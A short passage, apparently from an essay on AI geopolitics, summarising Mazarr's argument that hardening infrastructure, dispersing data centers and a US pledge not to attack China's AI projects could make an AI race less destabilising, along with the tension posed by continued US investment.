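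Governments can also make losing less dangerous on their own. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that AI will advance in many uneven steps instead of one sudden leap, so a country has time to protect itself. He recommends hardening power grids and other infrastructure, dispersing data centers, and having the United States formally promise not to attack China's AI projects. If a country could survive a rival's lead, it would have less to fear from that lead, and the rival would have less to gain by racing for dominance. But Mazarr also wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind, and Chinese officials might find that hard to distinguish from racing.
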